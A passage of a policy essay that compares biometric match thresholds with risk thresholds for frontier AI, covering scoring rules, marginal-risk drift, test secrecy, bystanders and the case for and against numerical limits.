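| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once when allowed several tries | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

A buyer who required 95% would accept all five models if it judged them on single tries, but reject all five if it judged them on consistency. The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had got its original version wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But errors also compound in any task with several steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps without an error only 74% of the time.

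For a dangerous ability, the middle row of the table matters most. Even if a model builds a working cyberattack on only one try in 20, somebody who can check the results and try 100 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one. Safeguards need the opposite rule, that every attempt must be blocked. A filter that blocks 97% of attempts still has a 95% chance of letting through at least one of 100, if the attempts are independent.

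Biometric standards bodies have dealt with this problem. FIDO counts whole transactions, limits a transaction to five attempts in its tests, and fixes the number before testing starts. It also takes account of owners who enrol several fingers, because each extra finger gives an impostor another chance. If a phone accepts any of B fingers, the combined false accept rate is

$$1-(1-\text{rate for one finger})^B$$

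FIDO requires the combined false accept rate across all enrolled fingers to be no higher than 1 in 10,000. A vendor that wants to let owners enrol four fingers therefore has to show a rate of about 1 in 40,000 for each.

The need to choose between scoring rules is a good argument for an industry standards body. The choice is technical enough that a legislature would probably handle it badly, and a developer choosing for itself could pick whichever rule gave the better result. Testers could also publish the result of every attempt, so that readers could apply their own rule.

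### Risk compared with what?

Unlike the false match rate of a passport gate, which doesn't depend on other gates, many AI thresholds depend on what competitors do. This is because they measure marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Jackson and colleagues quote Amazon's cyber threshold, which concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

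There is a sensible reason for this. A limit that ignored what textbooks already explain would treat almost any knowledgeable model as dangerous.

Other companies' models are also publicly available tools, so the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the threshold allows each new model to make a certain attack up to 20% more likely than it was with the tools already available. After ten releases, the attack could be about six times as likely, even though every model passed. Two companies could also release, on the same day, models that are equally helpful to attackers. Each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make nobody safer while the other remained available, even though withdrawing both would help a lot.

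Comparing a new model with an older one that the company judged safe has a similar weakness. If that judgement was wrong, the company repeats the mistake with every later model it clears by comparison.

Developers can slow the drift by measuring from a fixed year, as OpenAI does, but that doesn't limit the combined risk from all models. Concorde's regulators avoided this problem by setting a total acceptable risk and dividing it among the possible failures. To do the same for AI, somebody would have to set a total for the whole industry and decide how much of it each developer could use.

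Even an honest developer cannot do this alone. Marginal risk therefore weakens the first view more than any other difference. An industry body could divide up a total if every important developer belonged to it, including those that publish their models for anyone to download. A government could do it without the developers' agreement, at least for companies in its jurisdiction.

### What testers can't publish

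NIST could publish every draft of its limits on false matches because knowing them doesn't help anyone get past a biometric check. But the details of a biological weapons test can be dangerous in themselves, and those of a cyber test can expose unfixed flaws in real software. Outsiders can't comment properly on a test they haven't seen, so secrecy weakens the arguments for public consultation and for publishing full results. It also weakens the part of the case for government-set thresholds that relied on people being able to read and dispute a draft rule.

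Secrecy also helps government, which can employ people with security clearance and give them the whole test. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, suggest a compromise. The developer would leave dangerous details out of its public report but show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers would then have to trust the third party rather than the developer.

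Most of what outsiders need to know wouldn't help terrorists, so that danger is a poor excuse for withholding it. A developer can usually disclose how many questions a test had, how it was graded, how many times it was run and how well human experts did. McCaslin and colleagues complain that companies often omit such details. They cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company changed a public biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow it unless the company documents it well.

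### People who never meet the system

The people biometric systems harm are often easy to identify. A traveller knows when a gate doesn't open, and Rite Aid's customers knew that staff had accused them. But a bank customer may not notice when the software lets an impostor into their account, and somebody with an old custody photo may never learn that a police search returned it. Even these victims, though, had some earlier contact with the bank or the police.

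A frontier model could harm people who have never used it. This makes it harder to defend letting deployers set thresholds, because a company that uses a model to write software would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic the model helped cause.

The moral case for giving affected people a say is stronger for frontier AI than for biometrics, because they get little in return for the risk and never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one reason an organisation may accept a risk, but nobody can ask several billion people for their consent.

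A threshold can protect people who have no say in setting it. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk to vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The FAA asks aircraft manufacturers to consider ground crew as well as passengers. An AI regulator could protect bystanders in the same way. That wouldn't replace the mixed group of stakeholders that the experts surveyed in 2024 wanted, but the rule would account for the interests of people left out of the decision.

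### What carries over

One lesson from biometrics that applies however a tester measures the danger is that somebody has to weigh the consequences of a threshold. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in setting a limit on AI risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. The bank choosing a match threshold faced the same questions, but it had better data.

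The people who build a system should also not be the only ones who test it and judge the result. The Frontier Model Forum itself recommends an appropriate separation between a company's testing and development teams. That helps, but both teams still work for the same chief executive. Separation matters more for frontier AI than for face recognition because the results leave more room for interpretation. To favour a vendor, a face recognition laboratory would have to miscount matches, but an AI tester could stop trying to raise the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

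The consequences of a result also need to be clear before anyone sees it. FIDO makes vendors fix the match threshold before the test begins. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risks. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. A developer that does this can still change its mind about what a result means, but outsiders will see the change.

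### The case against thresholds

A sceptic can accept all this and still think thresholds are the wrong tool for frontier AI. Danger usually grows gradually, so a model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. A limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Jackson and colleagues find that many cyber thresholds depend only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence about real attacks.

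Sceptics can also point to aviation. The FAA recognises that nobody can test a complex aircraft system exhaustively, because nobody can identify every state it might get into. It therefore accepts checks on how the manufacturer specified, designed and verified the system, and these become more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. A sceptic might want AI regulators to use similar checks and require developers to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, without setting a numerical threshold.

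A "reasonably practicable" standard would be a useful addition to thresholds but a poor replacement for them. Somebody would still have to decide what was reasonably practicable and whether to release the model. Without a threshold, they would probably make those decisions once the model was ready, with customers waiting and a competitor about to release its own. The FAA uses both methods, and Koessler and colleagues don't want risk limits to be the only criterion either.

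When danger varies by degree, regulators can set several thresholds. The FAA sorts aircraft failures by severity and allows major ones about once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones once in 10 million and catastrophic ones once in a billion. Many AI developers already have more than one threshold, but they don't attach probabilities to them.

Jackson and colleagues would answer the complaint about weak evidence by building better thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the events that lead to a harm, with a probability for each event given the ones before it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. Suppose an AI model lets criminals send three times as many messages and doubles the share of recipients who fall for them. If better filters halve the share of messages that arrive, successful attacks would triple. If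 new data show that the filters work less well, an analyst can change that one probability and recalculate the total.

Phishing is a favourable example because it happens constantly and leaves plenty of data. For a biological attack, most of the probabilities would be experts' guesses, and a precise-looking total could give false confidence. The network would still show where the experts disagree. A larger uplift trial might settle a disagreement over how much a model helps a novice, but more testing of the model won't help if they disagree over how many people would attempt an attack.
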